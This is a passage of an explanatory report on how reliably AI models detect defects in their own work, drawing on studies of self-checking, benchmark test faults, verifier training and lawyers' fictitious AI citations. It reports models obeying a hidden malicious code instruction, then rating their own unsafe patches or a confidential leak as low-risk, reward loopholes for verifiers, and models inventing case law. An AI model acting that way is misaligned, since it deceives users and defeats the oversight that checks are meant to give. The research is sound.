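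The main standard for a legal memo may be the user's later judgement. A lawyer can check that the cited cases exist, but may not learn whether the memo's argument was the right one until the other side replies. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) groups legal analysis with fact-checking and medical diagnosis. In these fields, a checker can compare claims with evidence but can't show that nothing is missing.

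### Disappointing outputs and wrong specifications

An output can meet its standard and still disappoint. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, notes in a glossary that meeting the requirements a customer agreed to does not necessarily make the customer highly satisfied. It also advises extreme caution with the word "defect", which has legal connotations in product liability.

FrontierCode, a benchmark (a set of test tasks) for AI coding models, separates defects that rule out a patch from lesser flaws (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Its makers work at Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. They asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to sort their criteria into "blockers" and "non-blockers". A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, while one that is merely hard to read usually loses some marks.

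Deciding what counts as a defect takes judgement, because a patch can work for the user and still be defective for the next programmer who edits the code. One task called for a new function to print every warning in a program. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, but the patch failed a blocking requirement because the two parts of the message could end up in different places if somebody later changed the function.

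An output can also meet a specification that is wrong. Toyota's workers had this problem with the tapped hole that did not match its screw. The hole followed the design but was useless to the next station, so it counts as a defect in the sense used here. Sending it back to the driller would achieve nothing, because only the designer could remove the cause. Similarly, the check may catch a patch that follows a badly written request exactly, but the fault lies with whoever wrote the request.

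### Patches that pass the tests

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, measured how well a set of tests matches what the next station will accept. A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a patch to a project, and merging it means accepting it. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks built from problems that users reported in twelve open-source projects. The model is given the report and the code but not the tests, and it succeeds if the tests pass after its change.

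METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 35 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests before this adjustment, and about 24 points below it afterward. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

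Maintainers refused some patches over style, but others did not solve the problem or broke other code. Those patches were defective by almost any definition, yet they had passed the tests. The gap was about as large when METR counted every patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable, so fussiness over details does not explain it.

The rates are out of date, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after comments. These limits matter a good deal for judging how capable the models are, but less for deciding what counts as a defect, because the study still shows that passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer are different standards.

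The 68% is a problem for using the maintainer's judgement as the standard instead. The reviewers rejected about 15 of 47 patches that their own projects had accepted. Sandia's inspectors rejected a similar share of good parts, but Sandia knew which parts were good. The patches have no drawing to show which maintainers were mistaken, if any were. The reviewers rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches.

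A patch can still be defective after a maintainer accepts it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged patches by AI agents and found that their odds of later receiving a verified fix were 1.62 times those of human patches in the same projects. When merged, the patches that would need a fix looked nearly the same as the rest. Some defects apparently appear only when later stations use the work.

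### Errors in the standard

Tests can also reject correct work. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. In one problem, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one fault but the tests cover three, so models often repaired the described fault and still failed. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

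METR's study found much less of this. Maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 tasks, and they would have accepted a patch for only one of those tasks. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI chose problems that its model struggled with and a maintainer may refuse a patch that works.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the newer tasks were broken too. Some had tests that were too lax rather than too strict, so an incomplete patch could pass. According to OpenAI, tests in open-source projects are often too strict because programmers write them to confirm one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution.

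A correct output can be marked as a defect because the reference answer is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from specialists who had worked out the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have made errors in several problems where the specialists later found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Once they had corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems all proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

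In these cases the system's output exposed a fault in the standard used to check it. But disagreement prompted the second look, so a mistake shared by Astra and a specialist could easily have gone unnoticed. Two of the questions also left a convention unspecified, and the researchers had to widen the marking key to allow for the models' choices.

Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to find the cause of 308 errors across six physics benchmarks. The model was at fault in only 19. In 194 the question or the reference answer was defective, and in 95 the grading program had rejected a correct answer. For example, one model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), and the program marked it wrong because it did not recognize that this equals the reference answer, √6*P*/18. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, so these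 proportions do not show how often reference answers are wrong in general. But they suggest that as models improve, a growing share of apparent defects may be faults in the standard used to judge them.

If a gate in a working pipeline uses a standard that wrongly excludes the right answer in 5% of jobs, it will hold back 5% of even a perfect maker's work. Sending that work back for correction could make it worse.

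### What the checker receives

A sound standard helps little if the checker is given the wrong thing to check. Yin built a system in which a language model split a mathematics problem into parts, a conventional program checked the parts, and the model combined the results. The program passed all 42 of its own tests, but the system solved only 13 to 16 of 20 problems in each of three runs. The model alone solved all 20 each time.

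Yin traced every verification failure in the study to what the checking program had been given, rather than to the program's own judgement. Sometimes the model had split the problem wrongly, so the program checked answers to the wrong questions. In other cases the model changed the answer while combining the parts, and the program never saw the final version. The model also sometimes set the condition its own answer had to meet, and the program correctly confirmed that the answer met it, though the condition itself might be wrong.

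The program could also miss omissions. One problem had two solutions, 0 and 2, and the model gave only 2. The program put 2 into the problem, found that it worked and passed the answer. It could not detect the missing 0 because it tested only the solutions in the model's answer. Calculating the full set of solutions and comparing it with the model's answer exposed the omission.

Yin worked alone, ran small tests on one family of models, and also designed the scheme for classifying the failures, so the finding that every failure had the same kind of source is suggestive at best. The mechanism is easy to believe, though, because Shingo's dish of springs fails in the same way when the worker miscounts the springs at the start. When the maker sets the standard, even a mechanical check depends partly on the maker's judgment.

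AI agents now write many of the tests for their own code. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% had weak or no explicit checks of the result. A test with no explicit check still fails if the program crashes, but it may pass when the program returns the wrong number.

### Agreeing on a standard beforehand

People can agree on what counts as a defect before the work starts, as factories had to. Somebody had to decide how large a fold in Sandia's foil was acceptable before an inspector could reject one. A software team can likewise agree on what "done" means before anyone writes code.

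FrontierCode shows that software maintainers can turn the question "would I merge this?" into criteria, but doing so takes a lot of time. According to Lu and colleagues, the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks. They tested their criteria by writing a deliberately bad solution to see whether it would pass and a valid but unusual one to see whether it would fail.

Defining success in advance makes sense for a benchmark, because many models attempt the same task, and for a bracket, because a factory draws it once and may drill it a hundred thousand times. Most patches are one-off jobs, and few teams would spend a week defining success for a change that takes an afternoon. Agreement in advance therefore works best for recurring outputs, such as tables of figures that a model extracts from invoices.

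It also works well when the next station is a tool. A payment program needs an amount, an account number and a date, each in a fixed format, and uses nothing else the model writes. Engineers have to settle that format anyway to connect the two stations. A correctly formatted amount can still be wrong, but it can be checked against the invoice. The premise looks weaker when one counts every hand-off, not just the last one, where a person receives an essay or a plan.

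Agreeing on what counts as a defect in the legal memo mostly shifts the difficulty to applying the definition. A law firm can require every memo to answer the strongest opposing argument, but somebody then has to decide which argument that is, which is a large part of writing the memo. The criterion gives the checker something definite to look for, but the checker still needs a lawyer's judgement. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing such criteria is "inherently subjective", and they use a language model to grade qualities such as readability.

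So the premise is true only of some parts of some outputs, which is too narrow to support the argument. A gate can treat those parts differently from the rest. Yin describes a gate for printable designs that measures size, resolution and colours against production norms. It asks a person to judge whether a design looks good, and does not count an unjudged item as passed.

A law firm could do the same if it had a program confirm that each cited case exists and marked the argument as unchecked. ERA quotes a note to the ISO definition that information from the provider, such as operating instructions, can affect a product's intended use. A memo marked this way is a draft for a lawyer to test, much like a tagged car on Toyota's line.

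## How well AI models inspect their own work

The argument against enforcing the rule on AI rests on the premise that AI models cannot reliably spot their own defects. Researchers have tested this premise repeatedly since 2023, and their results seem to conflict, partly because "self-checking" can mean four things.

A model may check its work while still producing it, as when it writes "wait" in the middle of a calculation and goes back a step. It may also judge the finished work in the same conversation, with everything it wrote still in view. A person or program may instead copy the finished work into a new conversation and ask the same model to judge it there. Finally, engineers may set aside the model's stated verdict and estimate from the numbers inside it whether the answer is right. In a factory, the first three methods would correspond to a driller who stops halfway through a hole,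 looks over a bracket he has just finished, or inspects one of his own brackets without knowing he made it. The fourth would correspond to a sensor on the drill.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

In early tests, models struggled to verify their own reasoning without outside help such as test results, and their attempts at self-correction often lowered their scores. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) summarises these findings from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) and from 2024 work on reasoning and planning by Kaya Stechly and colleagues. Scores can fall because a model that wrongly rejects a good answer may replace it with a bad one.

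Self-correction requires a model to detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it. Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that models could repair a mistake when told where it was, but could not locate it themselves. To make mistakes easier to locate, Samanta and colleagues had eight open models write their reasoning one step per paragraph, told them when the final answer was wrong, and asked them to name the first faulty step. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of the choices led back to a point before the first error, compared with 17% to 67% when the reasoning was one running text. New attempts from such a point succeeded 2.7 times as often as attempts that kept the error. The location figures are approximate because the researchers used three Claude models' judgments as their reference, and all three agreed in only 68% of cases.

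A model can often find its mistake once told there is one, but the models had more trouble detecting mistakes unaided. Over all rounds of checking, they flagged 76% of wrong answers but also 25% of right ones, and they flagged right answers more often in later rounds. The process corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the maker's first answers are wrong. If 500 of 1,000 are wrong, these rates imply that the process fixes 54 and spoils about 20 correct ones. If only 100 are wrong, it fixes 11 and spoils 35. The second case may overstate the harm, since a more accurate model would probably spoil a smaller share, but it shows how a checker that is right three times out of four can still make the results worse.

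### Second thoughts during the work

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how readily models correct a mistake depending on where it appears. Tsui put the same mistake, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, which the model then had to continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the sum at some length when it came from the user, but added nothing and ended its turn when the sum was in its own answer.

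Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (success rate on errors in the model's own answer) / (success rate on the same errors in the user's message).

Across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that corrected 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would correct only about 28 of them in its own answer, even though it had the knowledge to correct the other 52.

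Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Models trained in long reasoning had only a small blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own answers. Tsui attributes the difference to training examples, because ordinary ones are polished answers with hardly any corrections.

Tests with planted errors overstate how well models find their own mistakes, though, because a model would rarely write something like 1 + 1 = 3 by itself. Tsui also collected errors that models had actually made and failed to correct, and showed them to the models as somebody else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models probably miss most real errors mainly because they lack the knowledge to recognize them, rather than because the errors appear to be their own.

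The word "Wait" may also lead models to abandon correct reasoning, which Tsui's test could not reveal because every item in it contained an error. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, asked four small models to state their confidence as they worked through mathematics problems. Their stated confidence gave almost no sign of when doubt was warranted. At the first wrong step, it was still between 95.1% and 99.9%, and in three of the four models it dropped by ten points or more on fewer than 1.6% of errors. When Theron inserted doubt after correct steps, the models discarded valid reasoning and solved up to 22.8 percentage points fewer problems.

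All four models date from 2024 or earlier and belong to the type in which Tsui found the blind spot. The result may not hold for newer models, which often reconsider without being prompted.

### A verdict in the same conversation

The easiest way to get a gate's verdict on finished work is to ask the model that did it. Programmers do this when they have a coding agent review its own patch before they accept it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking in a new conversation. Models wrote patches for problems from SWE-bench, the set of real software faults described earlier, and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers then ran the project's tests to see which patches worked.

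The ratings' AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The model's ratings scored 0.99 when the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, 0.92 when it appeared as the model's own previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response.

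Most of the damage came from higher ratings for bad patches, which are the ones a gate is meant to stop. Ratings for good patches changed less. In one test, models had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code and written an unsafe patch. They were five times as likely to approve that patch when it appeared as their own work in the conversation. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leaking of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, and at 0 when the leak appeared as something it had just done. Large shifts towards strictness were five to ten times rarer than large shifts towards leniency.

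Khullar and colleagues found that having Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before rating the danger of its own code did not consistently reduce this effect. In the coding tests, presenting another model's patch as the rater's own previous turn was not enough to cause the effect, and the AUROC stayed at 0.99. An engineer who tests a self-checking system on a fixed set of patches written by others would therefore miss the problem.

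The drop is better evidence than the 0.99. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed and describe their datasets as simple, so other work may be much harder to judge.

### What labels do to the verdict

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that models do not simply prefer their own work. They tested ten models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and all ten models then scored the resulting sets from 1 to 7. The sets contained no prose, so a model could not recognise its own writing style.

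Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average scores. Much of this was deserved, because some models chose better sets, which the other judges also scored higher. The preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

The judges' preference for their own work returned when the sets were labelled. Judges scored a set 0.43 points higher when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was credited to "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score but lowered the score for feasibility.

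Khullar and colleagues had found that stating who wrote a patch typically changed its score by less than half a point out of ten. The two results are closer than they seem, since 0.43 points is also small on a seven-point scale. Story ingredients also have no right answer, so a label can sway the score more easily. A sensible precaution would be to move the work to a new conversation without saying who made it. Crediting the work to another model might make the judge stricter, but it would probably also raise the false reject rate.

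### A verdict in a fresh conversation

Even in a new conversation, which removes one source of leniency, a model's opinion of its own answers may be worth little. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, school mathematics and science questions. A model acting as judge received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them, and declared the answer correct or incorrect. The answer came from the judge itself, from another model in the same family (roughly, the same generation from the same developer), or from a model in a different family.

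The researchers argue that the accuracy of such verdicts is misleading. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and then approves everything it wrote. Its verdicts are 90% accurate, yet they remove no defects. The researchers instead use a measure they call verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. This equals the defect rate before the check, *d*, minus the escape rate. The model that approves everything has a gain of zero. Verifier gain also predicts how much a maker improves if it keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer.

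Models gained least from judging their own answers, slightly more when the judge was another model from the same family, and most when it came from a different family. Stronger models did not benefit more from self-checks than weaker ones, and they were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own or came from their own family. The more a judge's usual answers resembled those of the model it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted.

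Lu, Teehan and colleagues suspect that strong models gain so little because they have already checked their work. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Such phrases do not prove that a real check took place, and four families are too few to establish the cause. The explanation is still plausible, because any error left in the finished answer has already passed one check by the same model, which will tend to miss it again.

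If so, self-checking may still be useful even when the extra verdict adds only a small gain. Some of its benefit is already in the answer, and a test that starts with the finished answer cannot measure that benefit.

These small gains are somewhat at odds with the AUROC of 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured in new conversations. However, the tasks and the form of the verdict differed. A model that rates every failing patch 7 out of 10 and every passing patch 9 has a perfect AUROC, but it might well call all of them correct if it had to answer yes or no. Engineers could correct for this leniency by setting a higher pass mark, provided that they set it using the model's own work, under the conditions in which the gate will operate.

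### Agents that test their work

The verdicts so far came from models that could only read and reason, but an agent can also run its work and see what happens. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work in a terminal, a text window for giving commands to a computer. In one example, an agent has to write a script that waits until a database is ready. Before finishing, it tries the script with an address that includes a port number and gets an error saying that no such database exists. The agent finds that its code misread the address, replaces the faulty part and tests the script again.

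To find out how often such checks succeed, the researchers identified when each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state on a fresh system, and ran the benchmark's official tests on it. They then compared the test results with what the agent's own check had found. They used language models to identify these moments from the logs and to classify the agents' checks, so the figures contain some error.

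The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. Their checks caught 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the right ones. Nearly every check gave a usable result, so the false accept rate was a little under 40% and the false reject rate a little under 10%. Sandia's inspectors let through a far smaller share of defects but rejected a far larger share of good parts.

When an agent's check found no error, the solution was correct 52% of the time. This figure mostly reflects how hard the tasks were, since the rates imply that about 70% of the first solutions were wrong. If only 10% had been wrong, a check with the same error rates would have passed a set of solutions of which about 4.5% were wrong.

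Alarms, unlike approvals, become less reliable as errors become rarer. When these agents reported an error, they were right 93% of the time, because so many solutions were wrong. If only 10% of solutions were wrong at the start, more than half of the alarms would be false. An engineer who moves an agent from hard tasks to easy ones can therefore trust its approvals more, but should expect a larger share of its alarms to be false.

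The work the agents did after their first complete solution raised the share of tasks solved by 25 percentage points on average, even though they repaired only about half of the errors they detected. Self-inspection worked much better here than would be expected from the tests without tools. The agents' instructions and tools may have encouraged them to check, and agents in other settings may do so less often.

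### Signals inside the model

A language model's internal computations, as well as its opinion of its answer, can help show whether the answer is right. As it writes, the model computes a long list of numbers for each word, called the hidden state, and a set of attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) trained a small program called Gnosis to estimate from these numbers whether the answer is right, without changing the language model itself.

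To train Gnosis, researchers had each model answer about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, then marked its answers against the known ones. For the largest model, which has 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), the whole process cost about $25 in computing. Across four models, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96 on new mathematics problems and 0.83 to 0.89 on new trivia questions. On academic questions, which it had not been trained on, it reached 0.74 to 0.82.

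Gnosis beat much larger outside judges in most comparisons, though less consistently than Ghasemabadi and Niu report. On answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in mathematics (0.92 to 0.85) and on academic questions (0.78 to 0.75). Gnosis's results are still remarkable because it has only about five million parameters and has no knowledge of mathematics or trivia of its own. Signs of a likely mistake must therefore be present in the model that made it, even where a model's stated confidence barely changes, as in Theron's tests.

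Gnosis was also nearly as accurate after 40% of an answer as at the end, so a pipeline could use it to stop a failing attempt early. This is close to Toyota's jidoka and to the sensors that Harada described. It is debatable whether this counts as self-inspection, since the evidence comes from the model that wrote the answer but a separate instrument, Gnosis, reads it.

The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell a model over the internet rarely give their customers. A version trained on a small model worked well on larger models of the same family, but it is not suitable for unrelated models or those with a different style of answering. The method also has to learn from answers that somebody has marked as right or wrong. A law firm could hardly collect 50,000 memos with agreed marks, so the difficulty over standards applies here too. The method can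 estimate that an answer is probably wrong, but it can't locate the mistake.

### Where self-inspection works

The benefit of checking depends as much on the kind of task as on the form of the check. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found larger gains from checking in Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than in factual questions. Solving a Sudoku takes a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. Checking a factual answer, such as a date, usually takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. Even on the tasks where checking helped most, models gained little from judging their own answers.

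Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, found a similar contrast when using self-checks to decide which answers to withhold. Five small open models answered multiple-choice questions. Phalod asked each model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to the word "True" as its confidence score. On difficult science questions, this worked well for some models. Qwen-7B got 40% of all its answers wrong, but only 12% of the half with the highest confidence scores.

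On questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, the same model got 47% of its answers wrong. Among the half it was most confident about, 35% were still wrong. The probability it had originally given its answer was a better guide to whether the answer was right, and didn't require a second question. TinyLlama, the smallest model, tended to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, with an AUROC of 0.36. Rewording the question lowered another model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.55.

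Phalod suggests that a model may notice when its reasoning is shaky but not when a fluent answer is false. The two sets of questions differ in too many ways to prove this, but a model that misses a fluent false answer resembles the factory worker who misreads the instructions twice.

The premise that AI systems check their own work unreliably is therefore largely true of a model that can only reread its work and give an opinion, especially when the defect is a false belief. A model judges its work more leniently in the same conversation, and starting a new one removes that bias but not the false belief. The premise is too strong for tasks where the model can consult something besides its own judgement, such as the result of running a program. It also doesn't account for the model's internal signals, which can be fairly reliable when engineers have access to them and enough marked answers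 to train on.

Most of the models in these studies were out of date by the end of 2026. Newer models may do better, so these rates may not apply to the best systems. But models can get better at doing work without getting equally better at inspecting it. Among the ten agents that Luo and colleagues studied, the share of detected errors that an agent could repair ranged from 24% to 76% and rose almost exactly in step with its overall success. The share of errors that it detected varied much less, from 49% to 72%. Even the agent that detected the most would have missed more than a quarter of its own defects, which is too many for its approval to be the only check before work that matters.

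## Returning defects to their maker: training and responsibility

Toyota's ban on passing on defects protects the next station and makes the station at fault deal with the cause. A gate in an AI pipeline can protect the next station by holding back an output. It is less clear what would make the model at fault deal with the cause, because a language model learns nothing from having its work rejected.

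A driller who gets a box of cracked brackets back will remember it the next morning. If a gate returns a faulty patch to a model, the model may repair it, but the numbers that determine its behaviour stay the same, so it is as likely as before to make the same mistake in the next conversation. To change that, somebody has to train the model further, rewrite its instructions or give it different tools.

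The company that runs a pipeline can usually change the instructions and tools, but if it rents its model over the internet, it normally depends on the developer for retraining. So a defect can return to its source through the model's training or through consequences for the people who built or used the model.

### Training a checker, and checking it

Most of the self-checking tests described so far used models that nobody had trained specifically for inspection. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the results when the Chinese company DeepSeek did so. The task was to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Checking final answers is little use here, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through bad logic, and many problems have no numerical answer.

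The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a score called a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an existing model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. They then trained a model, the verifier, to read a proof, list its faults and give it a score. If *s* is the mathematician's score and *s′* the verifier's, the reward was

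1 − |*s′* − *s*|,

provided that the verifier kept to a set format. It had no model solution to compare the proof with.

Under this reward, a verifier that gave a bad proof a score of 0 earned full marks even if the faults it listed did not exist. Such a verifier could still hold back bad work, but sending the work back would be useless because the maker would try to repair the wrong thing.

To close the loophole, mathematicians also scored the verifier's reports on whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score given to the proof. The researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to score reports the same way, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality score of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. Those quality scores came from the meta-verifier, so they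 are weaker evidence than scores from mathematicians would be.

### Rewarding a prover for admitting its faults

Shao and colleagues next trained a prover, the model that writes the proofs, using the verifier's score as its reward. When the prover had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Models that haven't been trained to check their own work show the same leniency.

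They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. The prover wrote a proof, then a report on it in the same form as the verifier's. The verifier scored the proof. The report's score depended on how close the prover's verdict came to the verifier's, and on whether the faults it listed were real. The total, again for work in the right format, was

reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (report score).

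A prover that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it describes the proof's faults well, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. For a perfect proof, it receives 1 if it rates the proof as perfect and 0.76 if it rates it as worthless. The prover is therefore rewarded for reporting faults, but much less than for writing a correct proof, so it does best by finding and repairing the faults before it finishes.

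This reward encourages the prover to give its best guess rather than report its uncertainty. Suppose its proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless. Leaving aside the marks for listing real faults, a verdict of "perfect" earns 60% of the report score on average, a verdict of 0.5 earns 50%, and a verdict of "worthless" earns 40%. The prover therefore scores best on average by calling the proof perfect, even though an engineer running a gate would want to know about the 40% chance that it is worthless.

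As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find and marking by hand became slower. The researchers had the verifier write many reports on each new proof and the meta-verifier confirm or reject the faults it reported. Each proof received the lowest score supported by enough confirmed reports, or a score of 1 if no report found a genuine fault. Unclear cases went to a mathematician or were discarded. This process replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed that its scores agreed well with those of experts.

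The final model both wrote and checked proofs. For each of the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best ones to fix the faults it had found. It repeated this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

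For a gate, the model's behavior on the problems it didn't fully solve is more interesting than its scores. Its proofs for the problems it solved completely passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real faults in its own work. Although the three contests had only 24 problems between them, and few pipelines could practically run thousands of checks per job, the model could usually tell when it had failed, which Toyota's rule requires of a maker.

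### Learning to work by learning to check

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated two kinds of training that DeepSeek had combined. For each of three small Qwen2.5 models, they trained one copy only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions.

The copy of the model being trained to judge first attempted a batch of problems, and a simple program checked its answers against the known ones. The researchers removed garbled attempts and problems the model never got right. They chose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so the model could not do well by always giving the same verdict. The model read each solution and labeled it correct or incorrect, and its reward depended only on whether that verdict matched the program's.

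Both copies then took six mathematics tests and judged solutions written by a different model. The table gives the percentage each got right. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model size | Judging: before training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
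| 3 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

The copies that had only practised judging solved problems about as well as those that had practised solving, and they wrote much less. The largest model used about 1,150 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem after learning to judge, compared with about 4,460 after learning to solve. Chen and colleagues think it had learned when a check was worth making and had stopped making pointless ones. When the researchers planted mistakes in the first part of a solution and asked the models to continue, the copies trained to judge recovered much more often.

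Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to judge also teaches it to solve, but not the reverse. The table supports the claim that solving doesn't teach judging for the two smaller models only. In the largest, training on solving improved judging nearly as much as training on judging did. Alternating between the two kinds of training produced the best solvers, with the largest model averaging 40.3%. But even the best judge in the table was wrong about three times in ten, far too often to serve as the only gate.

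### Whether the weakness will last

AI models may soon be able to spot their own defects reliably. Their current weakness seems to come largely from what developers have rewarded. Training that rewards right answers gives a model no reason to admit to a wrong one. When DeepSeek also rewarded a prover for admitting its errors, the prover, which had habitually approved its own work, began to find real faults in it. Tsui had similarly traced models' blind spot for their own errors to training examples with hardly any corrections. Marking the model's work also takes less human labour as training goes on. If Chen and colleagues' result holds for larger models, training them to check their work will produce right answers with less computing, so even developers who care only about right answers will have a reason to do it.

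Both projects were in mathematics, where somebody can score the work; a legal memo would be harder to score. Chen and colleagues needed a known answer to every problem, and they acknowledge that their results may not extend to larger models or other subjects. DeepSeek made an advance by doing without known answers, but it needed mathematicians who could tell whether a proof was sound. Training in self-criticism also can't supply a fact that the model lacks, and any maker trained to pass a check may learn to satisfy the check instead of the standard behind it.

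The premise is therefore probably temporary for work that somebody can score easily and often. There is much less reason to expect it to change soon for other work.

All of this also depends on a developer choosing to do the training. Bad brackets pile up beside the driller who made them, but a developer may never hear about defects in a customer's pipeline. The law can make a person or company bear the cost of a defect when nothing in the pipeline does.

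### Invented cases in court filings

For example, language models asked for legal precedents sometimes invent them, and courts have repeatedly dealt with filings in which lawyers cited these invented cases. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, no matter who or what wrote them.

The Nebraska Supreme Court applied this principle on 4 December 2026 to a brief that cited two fictitious cases. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief and could not explain how the cases got there. The court never established where they came from. It held that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. This rule is convenient for AI because the court can hold the lawyer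 who filed the brief responsible without working out how the false citations were produced.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* records that lawyers suing an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the airline questioned the cases, the lawyers filed what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. He punished them for failing as gatekeepers and for standing by the cases, not merely for the original mistake.

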